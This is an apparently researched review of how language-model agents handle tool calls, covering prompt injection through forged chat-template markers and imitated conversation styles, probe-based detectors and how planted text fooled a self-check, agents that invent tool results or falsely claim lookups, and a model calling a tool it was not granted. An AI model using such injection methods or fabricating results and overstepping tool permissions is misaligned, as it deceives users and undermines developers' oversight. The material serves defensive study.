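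One of their experiments used only the markers that the splitting option misses. The planted text closed the real tool result and opened a false one. Using the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 11.7 points on Qwen3-8B and 19.9 points on Qwen3-32B. This attack succeeded less often than the forged system message, by 25 points on Qwen3-8B, but it is much closer to a forged tool result. On Qwen3-8B, the reserved tokens also made more difference here than in the forged system message.

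### Imitated markers and familiar styles

Edelman and colleagues found that planted text can fool frontier models without any reserved tokens. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works through emails, calendars and files. The planted text used markers made of ordinary tokens to imitate an exchange in which the model had already answered and the user had made a new request.

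Models also refuse some requests from real users, so Edelman and colleagues had a user ask for the same tasks directly and compared the completion rates. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks for the user and 47.8% for the attacker. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% for the user and 22.0% for the attacker. Its attacker rate was 63% of its user rate, the lowest ratio of the six models. In a simpler test they designed, in which any task could come from the user or the attacker, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

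The attacker could insert any characters into the tool result, which AgentDojo normally doesn't allow. With AgentDojo's usual format restored, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. With a different standard format, it worked on both. The format of tool results therefore offers some protection, but not reliably.

They then asked models directly whether a given passage had come from a tool. Some conversations contained misleading content without false markers, and others had false markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on false markers, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about content. Qwen3.5-27B got every question wrong in both settings.

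Training Qwen3.5-27B on one kind of deception barely helped with the other. After training on misleading content, it scored 100% on new examples of that kind but 0% on imitations of Qwen's own markers. A version trained on false markers scored 100% on those and 0% on misleading content. A simple, correct rule is to find the latest real start token and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues argue that models never have to learn this rule from ordinary conversations, because relying on content or on anything that resembles a marker gives the same answer.

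Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, emphasize how style affects the role a model assigns to text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify which role the model assigns to each token. For training, they wrapped identical web text in the markers of each role, so the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about growing tomatoes.

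The probes rated the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning with the proper markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as a user's message. In four open-weight models, user-style text inside tool markers still had a user rating of 76% to 88%.

Style also changed what the models did. Ye and colleagues added false reasoning to harmful requests and wrote it in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Across six models, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% when they reworded the same argument in ordinary prose. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%.

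### Where the results conflict

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role. Zhan and colleagues' results contradict this as a general claim. Their paired prompts use the same words and style, but the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded 98% of the time with reserved tokens and 40% without them.

Part of the conflict comes from what each team varied. Ye and colleagues changed the style of the text or the real markers around it, so they measured whether style can outweigh a correct label. Zhan and colleagues kept the style fixed and changed the ids of false markers placed right before an instruction. Style and markers can both be strong cues at once. The choice of models also matters, because only one of the four models that Ye and colleagues probed belongs to a family that Zhan and colleagues tested, Qwen3. In that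 family, the text of the markers counted most. There is also some doubt about the probes, which were trained on single messages instead of conversations. Edelman and colleagues describe probes trained this way as an inconsistent tool.

The findings of Zhan and colleagues conflict less with those of Edelman and colleagues than they seem to. Edelman and colleagues couldn't place reserved tokens in the prompts of commercial models, so they showed that an imitation can be enough, which leaves open whether a real token would have added anything. Their imitation was also stronger because it included a whole fabricated exchange, whereas the main results of Zhan and colleagues come from one fixed block of text per model. When Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred spellings for the most effective one without reserved tokens, success on Llama-3.1 rose to 92%. Their 40% is therefore the success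 rate of a simple imitation, and a determined attacker can do much better.

Zhan and colleagues also explain an earlier result by Deng and colleagues, who split the markers on Qwen3-8B and saw the probability of the attacker's call fall only from 100.00% to 99.99%. The probability had started so close to 100% that it had hardly any room to fall. The same way of splitting reduced the rate of completed attacks by 54 points.

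A similar ceiling may explain the conflicting results for Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues found that the reserved token raised the attack's success rate by 0.3 points, while Zhan and colleagues found a 58-point increase. Yang and colleagues' planted instruction only asked the model to reply with a certain string, and a spelled-out imitation of the token already succeeded 99.7% of the time. When they added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data, reserved markers succeeded 98.3% of the time and spelled-out ones 50.0%. This 48-point gap is close to the one on InjecAgent. The token seems to matter most when the model has some reason to resist, which is also when a developer relies on the markers.

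### From planted text to a model's own

In all of these experiments, an outsider plants the text. Applying the findings to tool results that a model forges itself is an inference that could fail in several ways. The planted text imitates a user or developer, whose instructions rank above a tool's. A forged weather report has a lower rank than the user's messages and contains no instruction, so the model only has to believe it. It also appears in an assistant message, and Ye and colleagues found that models accept what looks like their own reasoning with very little scrutiny. False reasoning worked about as often with an absurd justification, such as the color of the user's shirt, as with a plausible one (60% against 63%). A model might therefore rely on a temperature it invented, with or without tags around it.

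The closest evidence comes from tests by Yang and colleagues, in which a planted tool result got Qwen3.8-27B to comply 66.2% of the time with reserved markers and 14.5% with the same markers in ordinary tokens. If the model responds to its own past output in a similar way, the round trip would make a forged result more convincing on later passes than when it was written. The size of that effect is unknown. An experiment could measure it by storing the same forged result in two histories that differ only in their token ids, then asking the model a question that depends on that result.

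### Encoding messages without the marker table

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, nameless tokenization, removes the round trip at its last step. They make a second copy of the tokenizer and empty its table of added tokens, so it has no way to turn a string into a marker. All message content goes through this copy. Where the chat template itself writes a marker, the software inserts the id directly. If $C$ is the set of reserved ids and $E_c(t)$ the set of ids that the second copy produces from a text $t$, then

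$$E_c(t)\cap C=\emptyset\quad\text{for every text } t$$

This protection doesn't depend on the tokenizer detecting an attack. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variations of the marker strings. With default settings, 27.3% produced a reserved token. The share fell to 5.1% with the splitting option on and to zero with nameless tokenization.

Nameless tokenization leaves the messages intact. On prompts without an attack, the token sequence was identical to the usual one and accuracy barely changed (88.9%, compared with 89.1%). Filters that delete marker strings are also safe in this test, but they damage legitimate text, such as a log file that quotes a chat template. On questions about such text, models scored 2.2% with a deleting filter, 8.5% with no defense and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

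Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and found two complications. Calling the tokenizer's inner algorithm directly, an obvious shortcut, drops leading spaces and deletes emoji, although it appears to work on the marker strings a developer would test. In Kimi-K2, the ids of five tool markers are in the ordinary vocabulary, so removing the table doesn't exclude them, and Zhan and colleagues had to exclude them explicitly. Yang and colleagues' guarantee presumably needs the same addition for that model.

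The effect on attacks depends on what the planted text imitates. In the two models whose templates have a tool role, the average success rate of false tool results fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8-27B. With the extra sentence in the system message, that model's rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7%. But false user messages still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%, and the success rate of false system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to the marker text now remaining inside the live user turn.

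The consequence for a model's own forged result again has to be deduced. Its tags would return as ordinary text, whether the model had spelled them out or generated them as reserved tokens. The tags on genuine tool calls would also lose their reserved ids if the harness saved the calls as part of the assistant's text. The model's past calls would then appear in a format it wasn't trained on. A harness that keeps calls and results in separate fields avoids this because the template writes their markers afresh on every request.

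No encoder changes how convincing an imitation looks, so Edelman and colleagues turned to detection. Asking the model which passages came from a tool worked well until the planted text told it always to answer "tool". After that, the method exposed almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and only a quarter of those on Qwen3.5-27B. Probes on the same two models, trained on conversations made of random tokens, were more reliable. The software has a record of each message's true role, so it raised an alarm when the probes classified part of a tool result as something else. This caught more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms in the test data. The same comparison could flag an assistant message that registers as tool output, as an imitated weather report might, but Edelman and colleagues tested only text that arrived through tools.

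## The same models in a prompted loop and with native function calling

In a prompted loop, tool calls and results are ordinary text, so the tokenizer has no tool markers to protect. In ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), the best-known such loop, the model is prompted to write a thought and then an action, which is its tool call. The harness runs the tool and adds the result after the word "Observation:". The cycle repeats until the model writes "Final Answer:" followed by its answer. The model can write any of these labels itself, including "Observation:", so a result it invents can look exactly like a real one. The damage depends on when the software stops the model and what the harness does with the text it receives.

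### Stopping at a string

Developers of a prompted loop can choose a stop sequence, a string that ends generation once it appears in the decoded text. Unlike a stop token, a stop sequence works however the model splits the string into tokens, but the text must match it exactly. A loop that stops at "Observation:" continues if the model writes "Tool output:" instead, and it cuts off a legitimate answer that quotes the "Observation:" heading of a lab report.

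A stop sequence at the end of the action, such as a closing tag that the prompt asks for, halts the model before it can forge a result or skip straight to "Final Answer:". Using "Observation:" as the stop sequence prevents only the forged result, which begins with that string in ReAct's format, because a model that skips to its answer never writes it.

### An action and an answer in one output

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (Gurram, 2026) ran 13 models as agents in a ReAct harness that had no stop sequence. The tasks involved calendars, weather and patient records, and the tools were small simulators that always gave the same reply to the same call. If a model's output contained both an action and a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action.

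The table shows what such an output could look like. The query, about the weather in Dubai on 12 October 2024, comes from the benchmark, but the model's text is hypothetical.

| Part of the output | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I need the weather in Dubai for that date. | nothing |
| Action | get_weather, Dubai, 2024-10-12 | doesn't run it, because a final answer follows |
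| Observation | 34 degrees, clear | nothing |
| Final answer | It was 34 degrees and clear in Dubai. | returns it and ends the run |

The third row is a text imitation. A stop sequence at "Observation:" would have ended generation just before the invented temperature, and the harness would have found only an action and run it. If the model had left out the third row, the final answer would have been a bare claim, and only stopping generation right after the action would have prevented it.

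Depending on the model, agents reported results without executing any tool calls in 0% to 42.5% of traces (a trace is the full record of one run). Among the nine models that Gurram used through commercial interfaces, 469 traces contained no executed call. In 462 of those, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness discarded the call.

The table breaks down the 469 traces by model. The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, in which the highest rate was 37.5% instead of 42.5%, so those figures are only a rough guide.

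| Model | Traces | Traces with an executed call | Traces without one | Reported a result anyway (earlier count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 2 | 0.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 6 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 28 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 30 | 12% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76% | 12 | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 81 | 14.5% |
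| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 120 | 12% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 190 | 37.5% |

These models executed a call in 65% of their 1,350 traces. If the harness had been able to parse and run the action in each of the 462 outputs, the share would have been above 99%. Three models account for 391 of the 469 traces without a call, which suggests that how often a model writes everything at once varies a lot between models. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

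The last column is lower than the share of traces without a call because not every trace without a call reports a result. In some, the agent could ask for more details or admit that it has no data, for example. Gurram treats some of the fabrication figures as provisional because people haven't yet labelled enough traces to check the automatic labels.

### How the failure went unnoticed

The main experiment measured how often a wrong argument in the agent's first call led to a wrong final answer. The harness replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. In an early version of the study, Gemini-2.0-Flash executed a call in only 5% of traces, so there was rarely an argument to alter. It therefore appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments, and Gurram credited it with "aggressive parameter rejection".

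Scores based on the final answer didn't reveal the problem either. A common shortcut marks an answer as correct if it shares some text with a reference answer. In Gurram's version, one shared word of more than three letters was enough, so an invented forecast could pass just by mentioning Dubai. By this measure, 61% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers were correct, while a panel of three language models accepted only 33%.

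*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) criticizes well-known tool-use benchmarks for giving a made-up value and a truthful report that the tool failed the same score when both count as incorrect. Even an accurate judge of final answers can miss this difference. A model gains nothing on such a test by reporting that it has no result, while a guess might be correct.

### From 61% to 93.5%

Gurram also ran one of the open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B, with native function calling. The model issued calls in 93.5% of traces, compared with 61% in the ReAct harness. These percentages don't measure how often it forged results, since a trace without a call can end in an honest refusal, and an agent that makes one call can still invent the result of a second.

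The figures do set an upper limit on one kind of forgery. An agent can report results without any call only in a trace that has no call, so if $C$ is the share of traces with a call and $F_0$ the share in which the agent reports results without one, then

$$F_0 \le 1-C$$

For Qwen2.5-14B, the upper limit falls from 39% in the ReAct harness to 6.5% under native function calling. It is unclear how far below these limits the true rates were, because Gurram did not keep step-by-step logs of the open-weight models. On the commercial models, $F_0$ was often much lower than $1-C$.

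The reason the call rate rose is also unclear, because the two conditions differ in several ways. Native function calling uses a format the model learned in training. It also normally gives the model a description of each tool's parameters, which the ReAct harness left out. That omission alone can have a large effect. When Gurram added the descriptions to the ReAct harness, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on tasks without altered arguments rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

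The rule that gave final answers priority may also account for part of the rise from 61%. A native interface puts each call in its own field, so a harness can run it whatever text accompanies it. Some of the added calls may be ones that Qwen2.5-14B also wrote in the ReAct harness, where the parser ignored them. On the commercial models, nearly all of the missing calls had been written but ignored. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-14B, a prompted loop could get most of the improvement by running the first action it finds and discarding everything after it.

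Gurram similarly describes fabrication as partly an interface problem. Native function calling, a stop sequence after the action, or a harness that rejects an answer following an unexecuted action should each remove much of it. A stop sequence halts the model before it writes the invented answer. A harness rejects the answer only after the model has generated it, and then needs another pass, but it also works if the model has closed its action in an unexpected way. Neither the stop sequence nor the harness check requires a model trained for tool calls, so a developer can add both to an existing prompted loop.

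Because the tools were simulated, it is also uncertain how well the rates transfer to working systems. Gurram ran a pilot with real tools and expanded it from 37 tasks to 320 pairs of runs, but it covers only OpenAI models and a different set of tasks. It therefore can't show how Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini-2.0-Flash, which produced 190 traces without a call, would behave with a live weather service.

### A monitor that mostly withholds answers

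A developer might leave the loop unchanged and try to catch invented answers afterwards. Gurram tested a monitor that decides whether to withhold an agent's answer. It counts errors in the calls, searches the agent's thoughts for words such as "unknown" and "cannot", and checks whether numbers in the answer appear in a tool result. In an earlier version of the study, the monitor reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong answers by 23.0 percentage points.

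A monitor that withholds answers at random also reduces wrong answers, simply because some of the withheld answers are wrong. If an agent is wrong in a share $w$ of runs and the monitor withholds a share $a$ at random, the expected reduction is

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = w\,a$$

GPT-4o-mini was wrong in 55.8% of runs without the monitor. The monitor withheld 33.5% of its answers and reduced wrong ones by 23.0 points, but withholding the same number at random would have reduced them by about 18.7 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor withheld 55.3% of answers and reduced wrong ones by 24.0 points, while withholding the same number at random would have reduced them by about 30.6. Of the 166 Qwen2.5-7B answers that the monitor withheld, 91 were correct.

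After re-analysing the data, Gurram found that the monitor did no better than random abstention and withdrew the claim that it was useful. Its apparent success had also depended on the flawed harness. Once the agents could see the parameter descriptions, they made few malformed calls, and the monitor did worse than random. It is fast, though, taking a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model.

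The monitor can't detect an answer that an agent invented without calling a tool, because there is no tool result to compare it with. To catch this, the harness could start with a much simpler check of whether it executed any call during the run. Gurram recommends that harnesses log the calls they execute and the results they receive, then check answers against the log. Signed receipts for tool calls build on the same idea. Checking against the log wouldn't require judging how confident the agent sounds.

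### What remains under native function calling

Native function calling prevents the harness from mistaking the model's text for a tool result, but the model can still claim anything in its final answer. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a LessWrong post, describes a small test of such claims, with 148 experiments on five open-weight models run through the hosting company Groq. The models received prompts asking for things such as the current weather in Tokyo, with and without access to tools. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I searched" and compared them with the calls the model had made.

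In one run without any tools, the author asked Qwen3 32B for Apple's current stock price. In its reasoning, the model mentioned a tool called get_stock_price and concluded that it was available, then answered that the price was $193.67. It made no call and wrote no imitated result, so a stop sequence or stop token had nothing to act on. The answer doesn't mention a tool, but a user who asks for a current price will reasonably assume that the model looked it up. Llama 4, given the same prompt, said it couldn't provide real-time prices.

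False claims of tool use appeared in 16.7% of trials for Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout, 7.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and none for Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2. The paper concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, but Llama 4 Scout had the same rate as Qwen3. The ranking also means little with only 6 to 14 trials per condition. A rate of 16.7% could be one false claim in six trials. A model that made false claims one time in six would still make none in six trials about a third of the time, and none in 14 trials with probability $(5/6)^{14}$, or about 8%.

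The method counted phrases such as "According to current data" as possible claims of tool use, but a model might use them for something it remembers from training. It could also miss an invented price stated without such a phrase. The author doesn't specify whether the calls went through separate fields, so the test can't represent native function calling in a comparison with Gurram's loop. The stock price is still a useful example because no interface can keep a model from writing a number in its answer.

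### Agents that assume a tool's output

In a larger study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) found agents inventing tool output in a setting where the calls probably went through a native interface. The agents ran on open-weight models and investigated failures in cloud systems. Each agent received a list of alerts and had to find the component that had caused them, using tools to look up components and follow the connections between them. Riddell and colleagues built the agents with LangGraph, a software library, and chose models that support tool calling. They left DeepSeek-R1 out of the tool-using conditions because it doesn't. The prompt nonetheless described a ReAct loop in words, so the set-up mixed elements of both interfaces.

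One of the 16 kinds of error they defined is "simulation or role confusion". In their example, an agent says it can't call the tools, assumes that a log shows a refused connection, and later cites that log as evidence. As the judge, GPT-5 labelled 3,073 traces. It found this error in 7.1% of traces in the ReAct condition (roughly 70 traces) and in 5.6% when agents first wrote a plan and then carried it out. It found none when the models had no tools and received all the information at once. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 labelled traces and agreed closely.

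The 7.1% is too high as an estimate of harmful forgeries, because the judge also counted cases in which the agent assumed an output but didn't use it in its conclusions. It is probably too low as an estimate of all invented outputs, because the judge was instructed to look for phrases such as "I'll assume" and might not have counted an agent that invented a result without saying so.

Among the tool-using agents, Llama 3.2 and the two Qwen3 models made procedural errors, a group that includes this error, far more often than the others. Qwen3 4B called tools in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. Agents in this condition didn't receive the map of the system in their prompts and had to explore it with tools. On one of the two datasets, Qwen3 4B's top-ranked path from the fault to the alert existed in the system in 1% of cases, compared with 13% when the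 model had the map in its prompt.

Here the interface made tools available, but the model rarely used them and guessed the connections instead. Across all models, traces with assumed tool output were less than a third as likely to contain a valid path as traces without it. This correlation may not be causal, since a model that struggles with the task may both assume tool output and fail to find a valid path. Under the planning condition, these errors often coincided with crashes and runs that hit the step limit.

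### Real calls that go wrong

An agent can still invent an answer even when the harness executes every call and returns every result faithfully. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examines runs in which a tool develops a fault, such as a locked database or a query that returns only part of its data. In between 6% and 26% of these runs, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained. This happened most often with partial data, in up to 38% of runs. When access was refused outright, the agent tended to report the failure honestly.

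This pattern makes sense if the agent takes the tool's output at face value. A "permission denied" message is hard to mistake for an answer, but a truncated table looks like a complete one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* traces the fabrications to the moment the agent first accepts the faulty data, before it retries or loses track of its goal. There were fewer fabrications when a second language model checked the agent's work against the tool outputs and told it what to correct. This second model had an advantage over Gurram's monitor because even a faulty tool leaves some output to check.

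A genuine result can also be wrong for the task if the call contained the wrong argument. In Gurram's experiment with altered arguments, a valid but wrong argument led to a wrong answer on about two thirds of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved. The agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. If a user asks about the weather in London and the call is for Manchester, the service returns Manchester's weather. That result passes every check on its origin, so only a comparison between the call and the user's question would reveal the error.

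### The comparison these studies leave out

Neither Gurram nor Riddell and colleagues measured how often the same model forges results under both interfaces with everything else equal, and the LessWrong test didn't either. A fair comparison would give the model the same tasks and tool descriptions in every condition. It would also need at least two versions of the prompted loop, one with a stop after the action and one without. Otherwise the missing stop might explain a difference between the interfaces, as it may for Qwen2.5-14B.

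The researchers would then have to distinguish the possible outcomes when no result comes back. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses separate labels for agents that skip a necessary call, ignore a result or fabricate an output. Its tools return values that a model wouldn't guess, so if an agent's answer contains one, the tool almost certainly ran.

The comparison would also need far more runs than the LessWrong test. Suppose that a model forges results in a share $p_1$ of traces in one condition and $p_2$ in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of traces in each condition should be about

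$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a drop in the forgery rate from 12% to 6% would take roughly 350 traces per condition. Gurram's 200 traces per model in the ReAct harness would be enough to detect a large drop, such as from 12% to 2%, but could easily miss a halving.

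## What hosted function-calling interfaces check

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies run their largest models on their own servers, and developers use them over the internet. A harness for a hosted model sends a list of messages and receives text and tool calls that the server has already separated, so the harness doesn't handle tokens. When the harness sends back a result, the server checks that it belongs to a call, but it can't check whether the result is true or whether a tool ran at all.

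### One request cycle

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Claude responds with a sentence saying it will check, then a tool-use block with the tool's name (get_weather), its input and an id that begins with "toolu_". A separate field gives a tool call as the reason generation ended. The harness runs its own get_weather function and sends a second request. This request contains the conversation so far, including Claude's message, followed by a tool-result block with the same id and the string "15 degrees". Claude then answers the user.

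Anthropic's interface has no tool role, so results go into user messages and calls into assistant messages. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle with separate items for the call and its output, which share a call id. The harness can either resend the conversation or send only the result with the previous response's id. OpenAI leaves the format of the result to the developer.

If calls and results don't match, the server rejects the whole request. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, the harness must return one result for every call in Claude's message, in the next message and ahead of any text. It must also send back the reasoning in Claude's message unchanged.

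OpenAI's server makes similar checks. In *Need Help*, Iyer got the error "No tool output found for function call" because the harness hadn't sent the result back. In *Issue with New Responses API*, another developer got the opposite error, "No tool call found for function call output", although the two ids matched. The input in the post contains the result but not the call, which probably explains the error. Amazon's Bedrock service, which also hosts Claude, compares the number of results with the number of calls in the previous turn. Drupal's *Multi-tool agents fail with toolResult/toolUse block mismatch* records a request that Bedrock refused because it had too many results.

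LangChain's *INVALID TOOL RESULTS*, which documents an error in a library for building agents, gives the rule as exactly one result per call. Write $I$ for the set of ids in the model's latest calls and $R$ for the list of results, each a pair of an id and some content. The number of results with a given id $i$ must then be

$$\#\{(j,r)\in R : j=i\}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i\in I\\ 0 & \text{if } i\notin I\end{cases}$$

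The content $r$ plays no part in this condition, and Anthropic even accepts a result with no content.

Some libraries fix mismatches between tool calls and results before sending a request to the server. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes a setting that repairs calls without results and results without calls. To repair a call without a result, a library has to either delete the call or add a result that no tool produced, and the added result would pass the server's check.

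### Who can fill the result field

When the harness runs the tools, results appear only in the requests it sends to the server. If Claude writes "Tool result: 22 degrees, rain", the server returns those words as text in an assistant message. They could reach the result field only if the harness copied them there.

The ids show that a request is consistent with itself, but not that anything in it happened. For an experiment in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, a report for the research company Answer.AI, Czapla (2026) wrote a short history in which the assistant had called a function named add_msg to add the message "hello", and the function had returned the status "ok". The call and the result both had the id "1". Both were made up, and add_msg wasn't among the tools in the request.

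Czapla sent this history to several models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different companies, and asked each model to add a second message. Grok 4.1 Fast reported that it had added "hello" and cited the "ok" as confirmation. GPT-5.2 also described the first message as added. A developer wrote this false result, so it isn't a forged tool result in the sense used here, but a harness that copied a result invented by a model into the same field would send an identical request.

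### Tools that the provider runs

Companies also run some tools themselves, such as web search, so the harness never handles those calls. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, such a call has an id that begins with "srvtoolu_", and its result follows in the same assistant message. A genuine result can therefore appear between two passages that Claude wrote. The harness can tell the result from Claude's text by the type of each block, which the server assigns.

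When the harness sends web search results back to the server, the server also checks their content. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each search result contains the page's address, its title and an encrypted copy of its content. The harness has to include this copy in later requests, and the server decrypts it for the model. If the copy is missing or altered, the request fails.

Anthropic's server can detect when a harness tampers with an encrypted search result, but not when it changes "15 degrees" to "25 degrees" in an unencrypted tool result. The encryption doesn't guarantee that the web page is accurate. It also may not cover every tool Anthropic runs, since the company's example of a fetched web page shows unencrypted text.

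Claude can simultaneously call one of Anthropic's tools, such as a web tool, and one of the developer's. Anthropic's server then waits for the harness to return the developer's tool result before running its own tool. The first response therefore contains a web call with no result, and the result arrives at the start of the next response. A monitor that flags every call without a result would raise a false alarm here, so it needs to match ids across responses.

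### A call to a tool that isn't on the list

Czapla's main finding is that Anthropic's server passed on Claude's call to a tool the user hadn't granted. Czapla was using solveit, a programming environment in which any Python function can become a tool if the user grants access. Claude called add_msg without that access, and the harness found a function of that name and ran it, creating a new note.

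To reproduce this, Czapla gave Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool, read_url, and turned off the harness's own check. The user's message imported some code and told the model it could use read_secret. When the user asked it to run read_secret, the model wrote a well-formed call, the server returned the call like any other, and the function ran. The result depended heavily on the wording, and with one added exclamation mark the same model explained that it had no such tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call about half the time, though Czapla notes that models nearly always refuse such requests.

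After reading the invented history about add_msg, Gemini and Grok models also called a function that wasn't on the list. GPT-5.2 didn't, because OpenAI's server limited its calls to the listed tools. Instead, it called read_url with an empty address in one run, and in another it fetched example.com nine times before reporting that it hadn't added the second message.

Czapla says OpenAI applies this restriction by default, but according to OpenAI's current guide, the default depends on the interface. The newer Responses interface tries to apply strict mode, which enforces the developer's definition of a tool, but falls back to best effort if the definition isn't compatible. The older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off unless the developer turns it on.

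If an unlisted function runs, its result is genuine, but this shows that a properly formatted call with a valid id doesn't prove that the developer offered the tool. The harness can check this by comparing the function's name with its own list. When Czapla left such a check on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an error saying the tool wasn't defined, and told the user it had no access to read_secret.

### Invented fields in a file edit

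A call can also name the right tool and still be invalid. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes such calls to the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. Each call gives the file's path and a list of edits, and each edit has two fields, oldText (the passage to replace) and newText (its replacement). Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added another field, such as requireUnique, matchCase or oldText2. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. In the calls Ronacher inspected, oldText and newText were correct to the byte.

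Ronacher couldn't reproduce the error with a fresh request to edit a file, but it appeared in about 20% of attempts to continue another user's long session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and turning on Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the error. The difference is large, but Ronacher doesn't give the number of attempts, and one session isn't enough to estimate how common the error is.

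Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the model in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has an optional third field, and the program silently drops fields it doesn't recognize. Training there would teach the model that an edit may have an extra field and wouldn't penalize it for inventing one. This would explain why Sonnet 5 also made the error when older Claude models didn't. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained these models, so this is a guess.

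### How constrained decoding removes them

Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that a call will name an available tool and that its input will follow the developer's schema, which defines the permitted fields and their types. It released the feature as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026.

Strict mode uses constrained decoding. The server translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. While the model writes a call, the server tracks the call's position in the grammar and masks every token that would break a rule. The same method could keep gpt-oss from opening a message in a tool's name.

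The table follows one edit through such a grammar, assuming that the schema requires both fields and forbids others.

| Position in the edit | What the grammar allows next | What Opus 4.8 wrote without strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the edit | the field name oldText | oldText |
| Inside the first value | almost any text | the passage to replace |
| After the first value | a comma, then newText | newText |
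| Inside the second value | almost any text | the replacement, correct to the byte |
| After the second value | only a closing brace | usually a closing brace, sometimes a comma and an invented field |

The error arises in the last row. After several hundred tokens of replacement text, the model closes the string and must produce either a closing brace or a comma. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it gives the brace a probability of 0.8 and the comma 0.2. Without a constraint, one edit in five gets an extra field. The grammar excludes the comma, so the brace's probability rises to 1. The model's tendency to add a field is unchanged, but the software can no longer sample the comma that would start one.

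Compiling grammars takes time, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* sets limits of 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters per request. Czapla's grammar for 15 tools took about a minute to compile, and generation then took twice as long. Anthropic also notes that a refusal or an output that reaches the length limit may not match the schema, and that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization.

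### What a grammar leaves open

A grammar restricts a call's structure much more than its values. Anthropic's version can require a number but can't set a minimum or maximum. OpenAI lets developers write their own grammars for some tools. Its example pattern accepts timestamps such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM", but it also accepts February 99th because it allows any one or two digits for the day. A call that requests Manchester's weather instead of London's is also valid in form.

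After the call, the model answers in free text, which the tool's schema does not check. The model can write "It is 22 degrees and raining" whatever the service returned, and even if the service never ran. Developers can constrain the answer too, for example by requiring a temperature field that contains a number, but that schema would accept 22 even if the tool returned 15. A harness could write a schema that permits only the returned value, but the server would then have to compile a new grammar for every result, and it would be simpler for the harness to insert the value itself.

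Constrained decoding also has to begin at the right moment. In gpt-oss's harmony format, the model writes a reserved token and the word "json" before the arguments of a call, and Ronacher points out that serving software can use this sequence as the signal to apply the grammar. A call written as ordinary text lacks the sequence, so it doesn't trigger the grammar.

### Calls that miss the parser

A tool call written as ordinary text doesn't run, because the server doesn't recognize it as a call. The OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call* describes an assistant that passes tasks to other agents through a tool. Sometimes GPT-5.2 wrote that it would look up the user's reporting line in the company directory, then wrote the call's arguments in the same message. The tool's name was missing, and the server returned everything as text. The poster had seen this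 only with GPT-5.2, not with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.1.

Another user in the thread reported that 6% of all messages failed this way. Some contained an invented list of calls, while others began with a garbled tag that resembles the header of a harmony call, with the word "commentary" and a function as recipient. If each message had an independent 6% chance of failing, the probability of at least one failure in ten messages would be $1-0.94^{10}$, or about 46%.

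The check on ids doesn't catch this. The server doesn't detect a call in the message, so no result is missing and the next request is valid. If the conversation continues, the model's input includes its earlier statement that it will look something up, followed by arguments and no result. The model might make the call again or answer as if the lookup had succeeded, which would be a bare claim. The posts describe missing calls but no invented results.

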